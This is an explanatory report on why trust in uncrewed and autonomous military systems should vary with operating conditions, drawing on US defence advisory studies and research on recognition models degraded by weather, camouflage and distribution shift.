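# Why trust in uncrewed and autonomous military systems varies during operation, and what that means for certification and oversight

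## What do trust and trustworthiness mean for an uncrewed system?

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, such as an aircraft, boat, submarine, ground vehicle or some types of munition. Older documents call these systems "unmanned". A person may steer one remotely by radio, or onboard software may make some of the decisions, and many designs combine the two. Armed forces use them to keep watch for longer than a crew could stay alert, to enter places that would endanger a crew, and to react faster than a person can. Whoever sends one out must judge whether it will do what the task requires. A judgement that was right at the start of a mission can be wrong an hour later if the weather, the traffic or the enemy has changed, even though the machine is still the same.

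### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes the decisions and the vehicle carries them out. Automation and autonomy both move some of those decisions into software. The Defense Science Board, which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, distinguishes the two in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). By its definitions, an automated system follows prescriptive rules with no room for deviation, while an autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal, using its information about the world, itself and the situation. Autonomy in this sense starts when someone delegates a decision to the system within set boundaries.

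Suppose a boat loses its radio link. The function is automated if the software follows a rule, such as steering home along a stored route regardless of what lies on it. It is autonomous if the software compares waiting, going home by another channel and continuing the task, then chooses one based on fuel and traffic. Everyday usage is looser. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) lists automated landing, waypoint navigation (steering through a series of stored positions) and automatic return to base after a lost link among proven "autonomous capabilities", although simple versions of all three would count only as automated under the 2016 test.

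People can still oversee and control a system that is called autonomous. The Defense Science Board notes that no machine, and no person, is strictly autonomous, so it sometimes prefers to speak of autonomous capabilities. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) reports that the UK Ministry of Defence defines an autonomous system as one that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control, although both may still be present. Krause treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The degree depends on at least three things: the command relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision that people delegate, and how mature and reliable the machine is. The Defense Science Board pointed out in 2012 that the division of labour can also shift within one mission. For example, an aircraft may fly itself to an area and then wait for a person to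 direct its camera. It is therefore safer to ask which functions are autonomous, and in which phase, than to ask whether the vehicle is.

Weapons are classified largely by who selects the target. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which the 2016 study summarises, defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human operator selects and authorises each specific target. Human-supervised weapons lie between the two, because the software may select targets but an operator can in most cases stop the engagement. In 2016 the Defense Science Board classed the vast majority of the US military's robots and uncrewed vehicles as remotely controlled.

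### Trustworthiness and trust

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the extent to which it will do what is needed and avoid what is not in given conditions. The Defense Science Board names competence, reliability and integrity among its ingredients. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system. Neither term implies that a machine has motives or owes anyone loyalty. The officer who launches a vehicle, the engineers who tested it and the legislators who funded it may trust it to different degrees. The UK research programme for which Krause wrote aims at systems "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", but people can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one.

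An imaginary patrol boat has software that navigates well in open water but badly in a crowded harbour. An officer ashore follows it on a screen and can take the helm by radio. If she trusts the boat in open water, she justifiably leaves the steering to the software and watches what the cameras show. If she distrusts it there, she is under-trusting it. She steers by hand for hours, which makes the boat no safer and leaves her less attention for the patrol. In the harbour, distrust is justified and leads her to take the helm before the ferries and moorings become a problem. If she trusts the boat there, perhaps because it has performed well all morning, she is over-trusting it and may not realise her mistake until the boat collides with something.

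Two of the four combinations are satisfactory, and one of those involves no trust. A programme that simply tries to raise operators' trust would therefore help in open water but make matters worse in the harbour. The officer needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's trustworthiness in the current conditions. The boat's trustworthiness changes at the harbour mouth even though its software does not, so if her trust stays the same, a sound judgement becomes a mistake.

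People also show trust in a machine by how much freedom they allow it. Krause, drawing on Bradshaw and colleagues, separates self-sufficiency, meaning how much a system can handle without help, from self-directedness, meaning how much it may decide without permission. Giving a system more freedom than it can handle may cause over-trust, while giving it less leaves it underused. This distinction is useful for design, but it assumes that a system's ability is fairly stable. The patrol boat can handle more without help at sea than in port, so the same amount of freedom can be too little at sea and too much in port.

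A little arithmetic makes the point about conditions sharper. One can write trustworthiness as a conditional probability:

T(c) = P(acceptable behaviour | conditions c)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the boat completes 99 per cent of its passages acceptably in open water and 70 per cent in a crowded harbour. If nine passages in ten are in open water, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70, or about 96 per cent. That average is accurate for the boat's record as a whole, but too low for open water and far too high for the harbour. A commander who knows only the average will probably trust the boat too much in the harbour, where errors do the most harm.

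### The operating envelope, design time and run time

The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a system has been shown to work. Aviators use the term for the speeds and heights at which an aircraft flies safely, and the Defense Science Board uses the phrase "envelope of competence". The patrol boat's envelope might have limits on wave height, visibility, the number of vessels nearby and the quality of satellite positioning. These limits interact. A boat that can handle mist and traffic separately may not handle them together, so a list of separate limits can make the envelope look larger than it is.

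The boat can leave its envelope without failing. It might do perfectly well in a harbour where nobody has tried it, but there is no evidence that it will. It can also fail inside the envelope, since a boat that succeeds in 99 passages out of 100 there still fails in one. The envelope covers the conditions in which people have evidence of how the boat performs, and its real abilities may be wider or narrower. Damage may shrink the envelope, and software that learns from experience may alter it in ways that its designers did not foresee.

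Engineers gather most of their evidence at design time, which here covers everything before use: specification, construction, simulation and trials. Run time is the period of use. People try to find the edges of the envelope at design time, but a person or instrument must still establish at run time which side of an edge the system is on. For example, designers may have learned exactly that the boat becomes unsafe with more than twenty vessels within a mile, but that knowledge doesn't help if its radar detects only twelve of the twenty-five that are there. The run-time problem would matter less if trustworthiness held steady during a mission, but the Defense Science Board calls its variations in operation "inevitable".

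### Contested environments and the fog of war

A contested environment is a setting in which an adversary tries to jam, deceive, capture or destroy the system. It is the main reason experience with civilian robots only partly transfers to military systems. The Defense Science Board explains that a company running a warehouse can often arrange the surroundings to suit its machines, and can leave the hard parts of a job to human workers until the technology improves. In many military missions, the surroundings can't be arranged this way, and sending a person to make up for the machine's limitations may be difficult or impossible. Outside cyberspace, few commercial systems face an intelligent opponent trying to defeat them.

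Jamming interferes with a radio signal by drowning it in noise, so the receiver gets nothing usable. Spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one, such as an imitation of the satellite signals a vehicle uses to work out its position. An operator has a chance of noticing that a receiver is jammed, but a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a precise, false position. The Defense Science Board includes safety features such as fail-safe and return-to-base modes among the design requirements that an adversary might exploit. For example, an opponent who knows that a boat turns for home whenever its link drops can send it home by jamming the link.

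An opponent can also lower the overall rate by changing the conditions in which the boat operates. The 96 per cent in the example above depended on nine passages in ten being in open water. If the enemy can crowd the boat with small craft on half its passages, and crowding at sea is as hard for the software as crowding in port, the overall rate falls to about 85 per cent, even though the boat performs as well as before in each condition. When an opponent can influence the conditions, the average over past conditions is much less useful, and the worst conditions the opponent can create matter more.

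Soldiers have a much older term, the fog of war, for their uncertainty about the enemy, friendly forces and their surroundings when they make decisions. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz did not use the phrase, although many people attribute it to him. Van der Hoeven (2024) searched the German text of his *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, and found neither "Nebel des Krieges" nor "Kriegsnebel". Clausewitz wrote instead that three quarters of the factors on which action in war rests lie "im Nebel", in fog. A modern English translation, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war*, has them "wrapped in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty", while an older translation has clouds instead of fog. *The fog of war*, an article on the expression's origin, credits the exact wording to an 1896 work by the British colonel Sir Lonsdale Hale.

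Hale and Clausewitz describe the fog of war differently, and both descriptions matter for uncrewed systems. Hale meant that commanders often don't know the real strength and position of their friends as well as their foes. An officer who has lost contact with her own patrol boat is in that position. Clausewitz, in *On War*, compares the uncertainty of all data in war to a fog or moonlight that gives things "exaggerated dimensions and an unnatural appearance". Fog of this kind distorts information as well as hiding it. For example, a sensor may show a fishing boat as a warship, which is a different problem from showing nothing.

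The historian Kiesling objects to the modern habit of pairing "fog" with "friction", Clausewitz's term for everything that makes simple things difficult in war. Clausewitz does not use the image of fog in his chapter on intelligence, where it would have fitted best, and Kiesling argues that separating fog from friction weakens Clausewitz's case. The objection has some merit here. Better sensors cannot clear up some of the uncertainty in war, but anyone who thinks of fog as only a shortage of information will expect them to.

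### Three kinds of uncertainty

It helps to separate chance variation, missing knowledge and deliberate deception, since each calls for a different remedy.

Chance variation, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty, is the scatter that remains when conditions appear to be the same. For example, a wave might lift the patrol boat's bow and make its radar miss a buoy that it would detect on the next run. Designers can learn from repeated trials how often such things happen and then leave a margin, such as a wider berth around every obstacle.

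Epistemic uncertainty arises when the people or software involved do not know a settled fact, such as the location of a wreck missing from the chart of a channel. One survey of that channel would help find the wreck, but a thousand more trials in another channel would not. Such gaps in knowledge are hard to close in war. Clausewitz complains that the information on which all plans rest is changeable and untrustworthy, and that much of it is contradictory.

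An opponent who uses deception chooses what the system will perceive. The past frequency of deception is a weak guide, since an enemy who has never spoofed a position signal may be waiting for a moment when it matters more. More data may not help if they come through the channel that the enemy controls. Clausewitz traced this difficulty to the other side's "living reaction", which by its nature works against any regular plan.

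The three can look alike on a screen. If the boat's reported position jumps by fifty metres, the cause may be ordinary noise in the receiver, in which case the officer can safely wait for the next reading. It may be a new steel pier that reflects the satellite signals and is missing from the chart, in which case somebody should correct the chart. Or it may be a transmitter on the far shore. Waiting could then be disastrous, so the officer should stop using satellite positioning and treat the last hour's readings as suspect.

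### Checking and approving a system

Four terms describe the official process of deciding whether a system is fit for use. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that a system built to that specification meets its users' actual needs. Test and evaluation is the official measurement of the system's performance, before and after the armed forces field it. Certification is a formal decision, based on evidence, that the system may be used for stated purposes in stated conditions.

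Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether that specification suits the system's intended use. Suppose the patrol boat's specification requires it to keep at least fifty metres from every other vessel. It always does so in trials, so verification succeeds. In a harbour channel sixty metres wide, however, the boat stops whenever a ferry approaches and blocks the traffic behind it. Validation there would fail because the specification does not suit the harbour, even though the software meets it. An authority might still reasonably certify the boat for open water, but the certificate would not cover the harbour, and a person or an instrument would have to notice during operation that the boat had moved from one to the other.

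## What have defence advisory studies found about trust in operation?

In 2012, advisers to the US Department of Defense worried mostly that crews trusted uncrewed systems too little. Their view shifted gradually, and by 2016 they were telling designers and commanders to expect a system's trustworthiness to change during use. Certifying a boat for open water but not for harbours depends on this later view, because it makes sense only if the boat can deserve trust in one place and not in the other.

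### The 2012 task force

The Defense Science Board wrote its 2012 report for the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, who was in charge of buying weapons and had asked for ways to use autonomy more aggressively. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory led a task force of twelve, whose other members included academics, retired senior officers and employees of military contractors. They visited sites and heard 24 briefings, most of them from the armed services and research agencies and six from manufacturers.

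The task force found that commanders and operators lacked trust that a system's autonomous functions "will operate as intended in all situations". Commanders did not clearly understand what they would gain and lose by adding autonomy to a mission, and operators often had to use poor controls. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made matters worse because the services rushed prototypes into the field, and many crews first learned to use them in combat. No uncrewed system with autonomous functions had formally completed operational testing before it went into service.

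Given that record, some of the distrust was probably justified. The task force treated it mainly as a barrier to wider use, and for certain functions it had a good case. It judged, for example, that automatic take-off and landing were proven and that the services underused them. But no system deserves trust in all situations, so operators weren't wrong to withhold unconditional trust. They needed a way to tell when they could trust a system.

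Their experience was a poor guide to harder situations. The Defense Science Board noted that most of it came from places where the threat was benign and nobody challenged American control of the air. Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a set of slides on the findings, also described the conditions as relatively benign. These descriptions apply to the wars up to 2012, not to later ones, but they show how trust can be misplaced without anyone being careless. A crew whose aircraft has flown for a thousand hours without being jammed has good evidence of how it performs in those conditions, but almost no evidence of what will happen when an enemy starts jamming.

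### Why one "level of autonomy" is misleading

The task force also objected to ranking systems by "levels of autonomy". Many of these rankings go back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose early work for NASA provided terms for describing how a person and a machine share a task at a given moment. According to the Defense Science Board, later users wrongly assigned each vehicle a single level for a whole mission. A vehicle can be at several levels at once because it performs several functions simultaneously, and people may delegate some while keeping others.

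The misreading matters because a single label can lead people to trust all of a system's functions equally. If a navy calls its patrol boat "level 4", an officer may take the label as a reason to rely on everything the boat does, even though the evidence may support relying on its steering but not on its ability to tell a fishing boat from a warship. The task force wanted designers to divide the work function by function instead, and to consider every rank of command as well as the vehicle's operator.

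Zacharias kept the term "levels of autonomy" in *Autonomous Horizons*, a set of slides he presented as chief scientist of the US Air Force, but he wanted the levels to shift over time as the task required. He disagrees less than it seems with those who dropped the term, because both reject a fixed level for a whole mission, which is the part of the old idea that most misleads operators.

### Five trade-offs

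Adding autonomy improves one part of a system's performance but may harm another without anyone noticing. The Defense Science Board described five trade-offs that designers make, knowingly or not, and the harm that can follow when they get one wrong.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | Intended benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected situations against resilience in unexpected ones | More precise results in situations that people understand well | Brittleness |
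| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | Commitment to a wrong plan, or difficulty revising it |
| Impact | Central against distributed control | Action at the right rank of command | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail shown | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, through risk management suited to goals and context | Breakdown of collaboration and coordination |

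Fitness and plans bear most directly on changes during a mission. An algorithm can be optimal only for situations its designers have modelled, so tuning it for precision in those situations can make it brittle in others. Planning software saves computing effort by assuming what will happen, but those assumptions may prevent it from detecting that the situation has changed. Even if an operator spots the problem, the software may be unable to find a useful new plan. The patrol boat, for example, could keep following its original route for twenty minutes after a convoy has made that route a bad one.

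The other three concern the people around the machine. On impact, the task force warned that commanders may distrust distributed vehicles without good reason and underuse them, or trust them with too much and be surprised. On perspectives, it pointed to Predator, an armed surveillance drone whose extra data had required 30 per cent more analysts, although only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. On responsibility, the warning signs included failures blamed on "human error" and groups passing the risk, or the blame, to one another. Murphy and Shields described a related problem, in which a person is responsible for a result but lacks the authority to control it.

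The Predator figures come from real operations, but the task force did not explain how they were calculated. They measure staffing and data flow, so they make it plausible that autonomy moves work around instead of removing it, but they don't show how often the aircraft did the wrong thing.

### The 2016 Summer Study

In November 2014 the same Under Secretary's office asked the Defense Science Board what hindered greater use of autonomy in every kind of warfare. Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general at the Software Engineering Institute, led a panel of nearly sixty people. Between February and July 2015 the panel heard from 25 briefers, including the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, and people from IBM, Rolls-Royce and Israel Aerospace Industries.

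In its second chapter, on trust, the panel argued that designers should establish trustworthiness before use and also provide indicators so that people can deal with "inevitable context-based variations in operational trustworthiness" while the system is running. In 2012 the board had described operators who doubted that functions would work in all situations. It now accepted that the functions would sometimes fail, and asked how people would know when a system no longer deserved trust.

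The chapter lists six barriers to trust. According to the panel, these arise in teams of people and machines and can undermine even a carefully designed system.

One barrier to trust is that machines sense and reason differently from people. A vehicle may have sensors that its operator lacks, so the two may have different information about the same place. Some software, such as a deep neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), also reaches its answers in ways a person would not. An operator therefore can't safely assume that a scene she finds easy to interpret is also easy for the machine.

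Machines may also lack awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Monitoring a battery is simple, but detecting that the vehicle has gone beyond its design assumptions is much harder. The panel gave ice on a wing and jammed communications as examples of ordinary external conditions to detect, and spoofed satellite positioning as a subtler one. After detecting such a condition, the system must also adapt to it.

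The next barrier is low observability, predictability, directability and auditability. A system has low observability if teammates cannot see its current state, and low predictability if they cannot anticipate what it will do next. Its directability is low if they cannot correct or stop it in time. Its auditability is low if investigators have no permanent, understandable record of the reasons for its actions.

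People and machines may also have a poor understanding of each other's goals. The panel had in mind airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to do one thing while the flight computer was doing another. Zacharias gives the example of a China Airlines Airbus approaching Nagoya in Japan. The crew tried to keep descending towards the runway while the autopilot carried out a programmed "go-around", in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The autopilot pitched the nose up steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Training can reduce such conflicts, but the panel thought future machines might also need better information about what the operator is trying to achieve.

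Ineffective interfaces slow operators down. Pointing and clicking with a mouse may take too long when a decision is urgent. The panel suggested using spoken or written language and clearer visual displays.

Finally, some systems learn from experience, so their abilities and limits change and the checks that engineers made at the start no longer cover them. The panel suggested giving human teammates a record of the system's training, much as rank and past service tell soldiers something about a new colleague. It also proposed that people and machines rehearse missions together, which would give each side more realistic expectations of the other.

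This list mixes things that make a system less trustworthy with things that stop people from noticing. A slow display doesn't affect the patrol boat's steering, but the officer may learn about a problem too late. Poor detection of a false position signal does both, because the boat goes the wrong way while its display shows no problem. A better display would help in the first case but do little in the second, because the boat has no correct position to display.

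### Too much trust and too little

The Defense Science Board warned in 2016 that both over-trust and under-trust lead people to misapply autonomous systems, and that this can happen during design and development as well as in operation. It said that the decision to deploy a system requires trust that the system will perform effectively in its intended use and that using it won't have serious unintended consequences. Someone could reasonably have the first kind of trust without the second, for example in a weapon that nearly always hits the right target but whose rare errors have unacceptable consequences.

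The automatic landing systems that the services underused before 2012 are a plausible case of under-trust. Zacharias's example of over-trust comes from civil aviation. A DC-10 airliner landed at Kennedy Airport in New York about halfway down the runway and some 50 knots above its target speed, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle. The crew had apparently not been monitoring the airspeed and never detected the fault.

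Both panels had instructions to find ways of using more autonomy, and several members worked for companies that sell it. That is a reason for some caution when they describe distrust as an obstacle. Their warnings about over-trust are more persuasive because acting on them would mean using autonomy less in some situations.

### Tate's objection to "building in" trust

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, produced *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) for the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The paper denies that trust is a single thing and rejects the claim, common among technology executives and policy writers, that developers can build trust into a system. Trust depends on the person as well as the system, and it changes with what that person sees the system do, with familiarity, and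 with outside influences that the designer does not control.

Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that, when people use it correctly, dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. Its intended users must also dependably use it correctly. This requirement about users is wider than the board's list of competence, reliability and integrity, because it counts a design as untrustworthy if people cannot work with it properly. Tate's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. The software may perform exactly as specified, but people are bad at doing this.

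He supports the condition with evidence from medicine. In controlled experiments, software for interpreting medical images helped physicians identify cancers. In ordinary clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. Researchers have attributed the difference to a "laboratory effect", meaning that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If that explanation is right and applies to soldiers too, a trial with attentive operators will make a system look more trustworthy than it will be on an ordinary night watch. The evidence comes from a very different job, so it justifies looking for the effect in military trials but doesn't show how large it would be.

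A calculation by Zacharias shows how much depends on the way people and machines work together. Suppose that a person is right 90 per cent of the time and a machine 85 per cent. If each judges the situation separately, and the team succeeds whenever at least one of them is right, then

reliability = 1 − (1 − 0.90)(1 − 0.85) = 0.985

If the person instead sees only what the machine passes on, and both must be right, then

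reliability = 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The person and the machine are equally good in both cases, but one team fails about 1.5 per cent of the time and the other 23.5 per cent. Both figures assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's, and the lower figure also assumes that the team can tell which of the two is right. Neither assumption is safe in war. Thick mist can mislead the officer and the software at the same time, so a second opinion may help less just when the team needs it.

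### Whose trust?

Tate would replace general talk of trust with assurance. A system is assured when the relevant authority has enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts. Judging this requires asking whose confidence matters, how much is needed given the risks, and how much the evidence supports. An assurance case sets out the answers as explicit arguments, each with its evidence. The purpose of testing is then to produce the evidence needed for those arguments.

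Different people will need different arguments to trust a system. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators but may well have reassured the public. In a military setting, he says, the commander needs assurance, while the operator needs to rely on the system to the right degree. That reliance depends on training, familiarity and the design of the controls as well as good test results.

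This disagreement is partly about wording. Tate concedes that some writers who speak of "building in trust" mean building systems that deserve it, and he does not object to that. His position is also consistent with the Defense Science Board's request that designers make systems trustworthy. In 2016 the board called trust complex and multidimensional, and it located the barriers to trust in the relationship between people and machines, much as Tate does with his third condition.

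The Defense Science Board and Tate do disagree about aims. In 2012 the board recommended training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". Tate would accept the training, because he calls for deliberate work beyond design and testing, but he would reject more trust as its goal. His position is stronger, because more trust helps only where the system deserves it. The board's later warning about over-trust supports his view, though the board continued to speak of building trust.

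The studies also disagree about explanations. The Defense Science Board hoped that transparent and traceable designs would help explain a machine's decisions, and it said that operators, commanders, testers, lawmakers and the public all need to know that someone can handle changes in trustworthiness. Tate doubts that one kind of transparency could serve them all. An operator with ten seconds to decide may need a single warning light, while a regulator may need a year of test records. Designers could provide both, but they would have to plan for them separately.

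The two approaches also apply at different times. For Tate, assurance is an authority's decision that a system may be used in stated contexts, and he says little about how anyone would notice that a context had changed. The board's call for indicators at run time addresses that problem.

### What the finding rests on

The panels relied mainly on briefings, published research and their members' judgement. The 2016 chapter on trust reports no trial that measured how a system's trustworthiness changed during a mission. However, the claim that variation is inevitable needs little experimental support by itself. Trustworthiness could stay constant only if a system performed equally well in all the conditions it met, or if the conditions never changed, and few people would expect either in war.

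Expert judgement is a much weaker guide to how large the variations are, how quickly they occur and how much warning precedes them than it is to whether they occur at all. A fall from 99 to 98 per cent and a fall from 99 to 70 per cent would both count as variation, but the first might justify a note in the manual, while the second might justify forbidding the use altogether.

The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of the same people worked on them. Six people listed as members or senior advisers of the 2012 task force, including both chairs, also served on the 2016 panel. Zacharias, another member of that panel, listed nearly the same barriers to trust as the 2016 report while it was awaiting release. His slides therefore reflect the panel's thinking but do not independently confirm it.

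The research behind the reports overlaps as well. The Defense Science Board based its 2012 criticism of brittle designs partly on a book co-written by David Woods, who sat on the task force. In 2016 it took its account of observability, predictability and directability from a paper co-written by Jeffrey Bradshaw, a member of that year's panel. Krause's British work also draws on Bradshaw. The field has few experts, so governments reasonably consult them, but if those experts share a mistaken assumption, it could appear in every report.

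Tate's paper is more independent. He was on neither panel and cites neither report, but he reached a compatible view. He ties confidence to specified contexts and rejects both too much trust and too little. He also argued from existing literature and ran no experiments, so his paper strengthens the reasoning but does not test the board's claim about change during a mission.

Accidents are the strongest evidence in these documents, but they have limits. The accidents Zacharias describes involved airliners with trained crews on board, who could feel the aircraft move and look out of the window. An officer watching a boat on a screen has fewer clues. Investigators also study such flights because something went wrong. They can establish that a crew relied on a faulty throttle, but they can't tell from accidents alone how often misplaced trust leads to harm. For that, they would also need a count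 of the flights on which crews caught similar faults in time.

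## Why does the same system perform differently when conditions change?

The patrol boat runs the same software in a crowded harbour as in open water, but the software receives different information, which may no longer resemble what the designers prepared for. In 2016 the Defense Science Board divided the technology behind autonomous systems into sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and teaming with people or other machines. Bad conditions can degrade any of these, and an error early in a mission often causes harm much later.

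### One mission from sensing to acting

Suppose the officer sends the uncrewed boat into a strait at dawn to find a missile boat among the local fishing fleet and follow it at a safe distance. Only she may decide on any further action. The uncrewed boat has a camera, a radar, a satellite-navigation receiver and a radio.

In good light, the camera can pick out individual hulls from far away. Fog obscures their edges, smoke from a burning ship hides some of them completely, and spray leaves drops on the lens. Waves return radar echoes, known as clutter, which can hide a small hull, and jamming can overwhelm the radar. The sensors may be working perfectly throughout. The camera still takes as many pictures per second, but each contains less information for distinguishing one vessel from another.

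The software then has to label what the sensors have picked up. In UNN's September 2026 article *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the AI in modern drones as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and steers accordingly. It does not understand the situation as an operator does. Clutter makes the comparison harder, since two boats side by side may look like one long one, and smoke may hide everything but a bow and a mast. A decoy, which imitates a target, leads to a wrong label even when the view is clear and the sensors are accurate.

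The boat uses these labels and its own position to plan a course. Without satellite navigation, it has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. If a one-knot current carries it sideways and nothing on board detects the drift, the estimate is off by more than 900 metres after thirty minutes. Spoofed satellite signals can produce an error just as large. In both cases, the planner may work well but plan a route from the wrong position.

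A good plan can fail in rough water because the uncrewed boat turns more slowly than the plan allowed for, which makes a gap between two trawlers too narrow. Radio jamming may prevent an officer's order to turn away from reaching the boat, even though the rudder still works.

### How errors pass from one step to the next

Some invented figures show how quickly errors add up. Suppose that sensing, recognising, planning and acting each go right 95 per cent of the time, provided that the earlier steps went right. The chance that the whole mission goes right is then

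0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If fog lowers sensing and recognising to 80 per cent each and leaves the other two alone, it becomes

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58

Two steps have lost 15 percentage points each, and the mission as a whole has lost more than 20.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every error as final. A boat that loses its target behind smoke may find it again a minute later. But the calculation also ignores how an error can affect the information the system collects next. If the software labels a trawler as the missile boat, the planner steers to keep the trawler in view. The camera then collects hundreds of good pictures of the trawler while the missile boat leaves the area.

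A navigation error can also make a system misidentify objects. For example, a boat's software might ignore any radar echo that coincides with a buoy on the chart. If its estimate of the boat's position is off by half a mile, it will classify the real buoy as a vessel, and it may ignore a vessel at the buoy's miscalculated position.

Distances are greater in the air. One expert in UNN's article warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error on the way could make it act against its purpose and endanger friendly forces or civilians. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but the geometry supports it. An uncorrected heading error of one degree puts the drone about 3.5 kilometres off course after 200 kilometres. If it then starts looking for trucks, it may correctly recognise trucks that belong to an army it was not sent to attack.

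Jamming can also make a vehicle lose track of its position at the same moment as it loses contact with the person who might have noticed the error. UNN reports that jamming in Ukraine targets satellite navigation, control channels and data transmission.

### Distribution shift

Developers train most modern recognition software by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. This makes errors rare on average for the mix of cases in the training data, but does not guarantee low error rates for any other mix. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use, where "distribution" means how often each kind of case occurs.

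Conditions can change in several ways. The same vessels may look different because of fog or a new coat of paint. They may look the same but turn up in different proportions, with forty fishing boats for every warship instead of four. Or the correct classification may change even though the vessels look the same, for instance when an enemy starts laying mines from fishing boats. A better camera might help in fog, but it wouldn't help when the correct classification has changed.

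*Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) describes a way to isolate the effects of weather. Its images come from a drone simulator that can show the same scene in dust, fog, falling leaves, rain or snow. One kind of weather dominates each training set, so researchers can test a detector both in the weather it learned from and in other weather. Fog scored 73.3 on a measure of how much two sets of images differ, which suggests a large shift, but a detector's errors don't necessarily increase with that score.

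A change in conditions may degrade software's performance more than a person would expect, because the software may have learned a shortcut. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcuts as visual cues that predict the right answer in the training pictures but not elsewhere. Training favours any cue that works, so if the outline of a long barrel is enough to tell a howitzer from every other vehicle in the training pictures, the software does not need to learn about the wheels.

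The team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how a detector performs when camouflage hides such cues. They trained it on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on seven of those types, using 190 pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 303 of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide them from several kinds of sensor. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that reflects how well it both identifies vehicles and locates them in the picture.

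| Test pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 |
| Foliage | 54.1 |
| Netting | 60.4 |
| Multi-spectral cover | 75.4 |

Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. Foliage and nets break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral covers mostly change its surface.

Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. Even crude black bars across the training pictures raised it to 62.6. But the generator drew multi-spectral covers badly, and the detector's score on real ones fell from 75.4 to 70.9. Results varied enough between training runs that this drop could be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that preparing a system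 for nets also prepares it for other covers. The test pictures came from the web, and the team used only one detector, so other detectors might lose more or less.

### Weather and partly hidden vehicles

Fine, scattered obstructions can impair image recognition more than large ones. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures to written descriptions, on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. The tests covered a growing share of each photograph with grey, either in large connected pieces, such as vertical bars, or in fine streaks or dots that represented rain or snow.

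One model correctly identified 81 per cent of the vehicles in clear pictures. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, to about 59 per cent, when bars covered about 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60.2 points, to about 21 per cent, when rain covered the same share.

The researchers also made heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most affect a model's answer. When a solid block slid across the picture, the model they examined still relied on the visible parts of the vehicle. When rain covered 20 per cent of the picture, the model had already begun to rely on the background as well.

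A model's accuracy on clear images was a poor guide to its accuracy in snow. Two models each identified 34.8 per cent of the vehicles correctly in clear images. Averaged over all amounts of snow, one kept 60 per cent of that accuracy and the other only 38.2 per cent.

Extra training could make a model more accurate on clear pictures but less accurate in snow. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the last stage of one model on military vehicles, and its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 84 per cent. When simulated snow covered 30 per cent of the picture, its accuracy was 43.1 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for the version without retraining. A buyer who compared the two only on clear pictures would have chosen the one that performed worse at that level of snow. Retraining the whole model avoided the problem and gave at least equal accuracy at every level of snow. The team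 used grey masks to imitate snow and ran each test once, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact figures.

Accuracy can also vary widely between real videos. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) gave the model that had scored 81 per cent on clear photographs 289 images of vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. The model had to identify only broad categories, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery, which should be easier than naming 18 types. It was right 81 per cent of the time in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. The researchers linked the difference to video quality.

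Three videos are too few to show how often such a drop occurs. Images from the same video also resemble one another, so each percentage is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent images.

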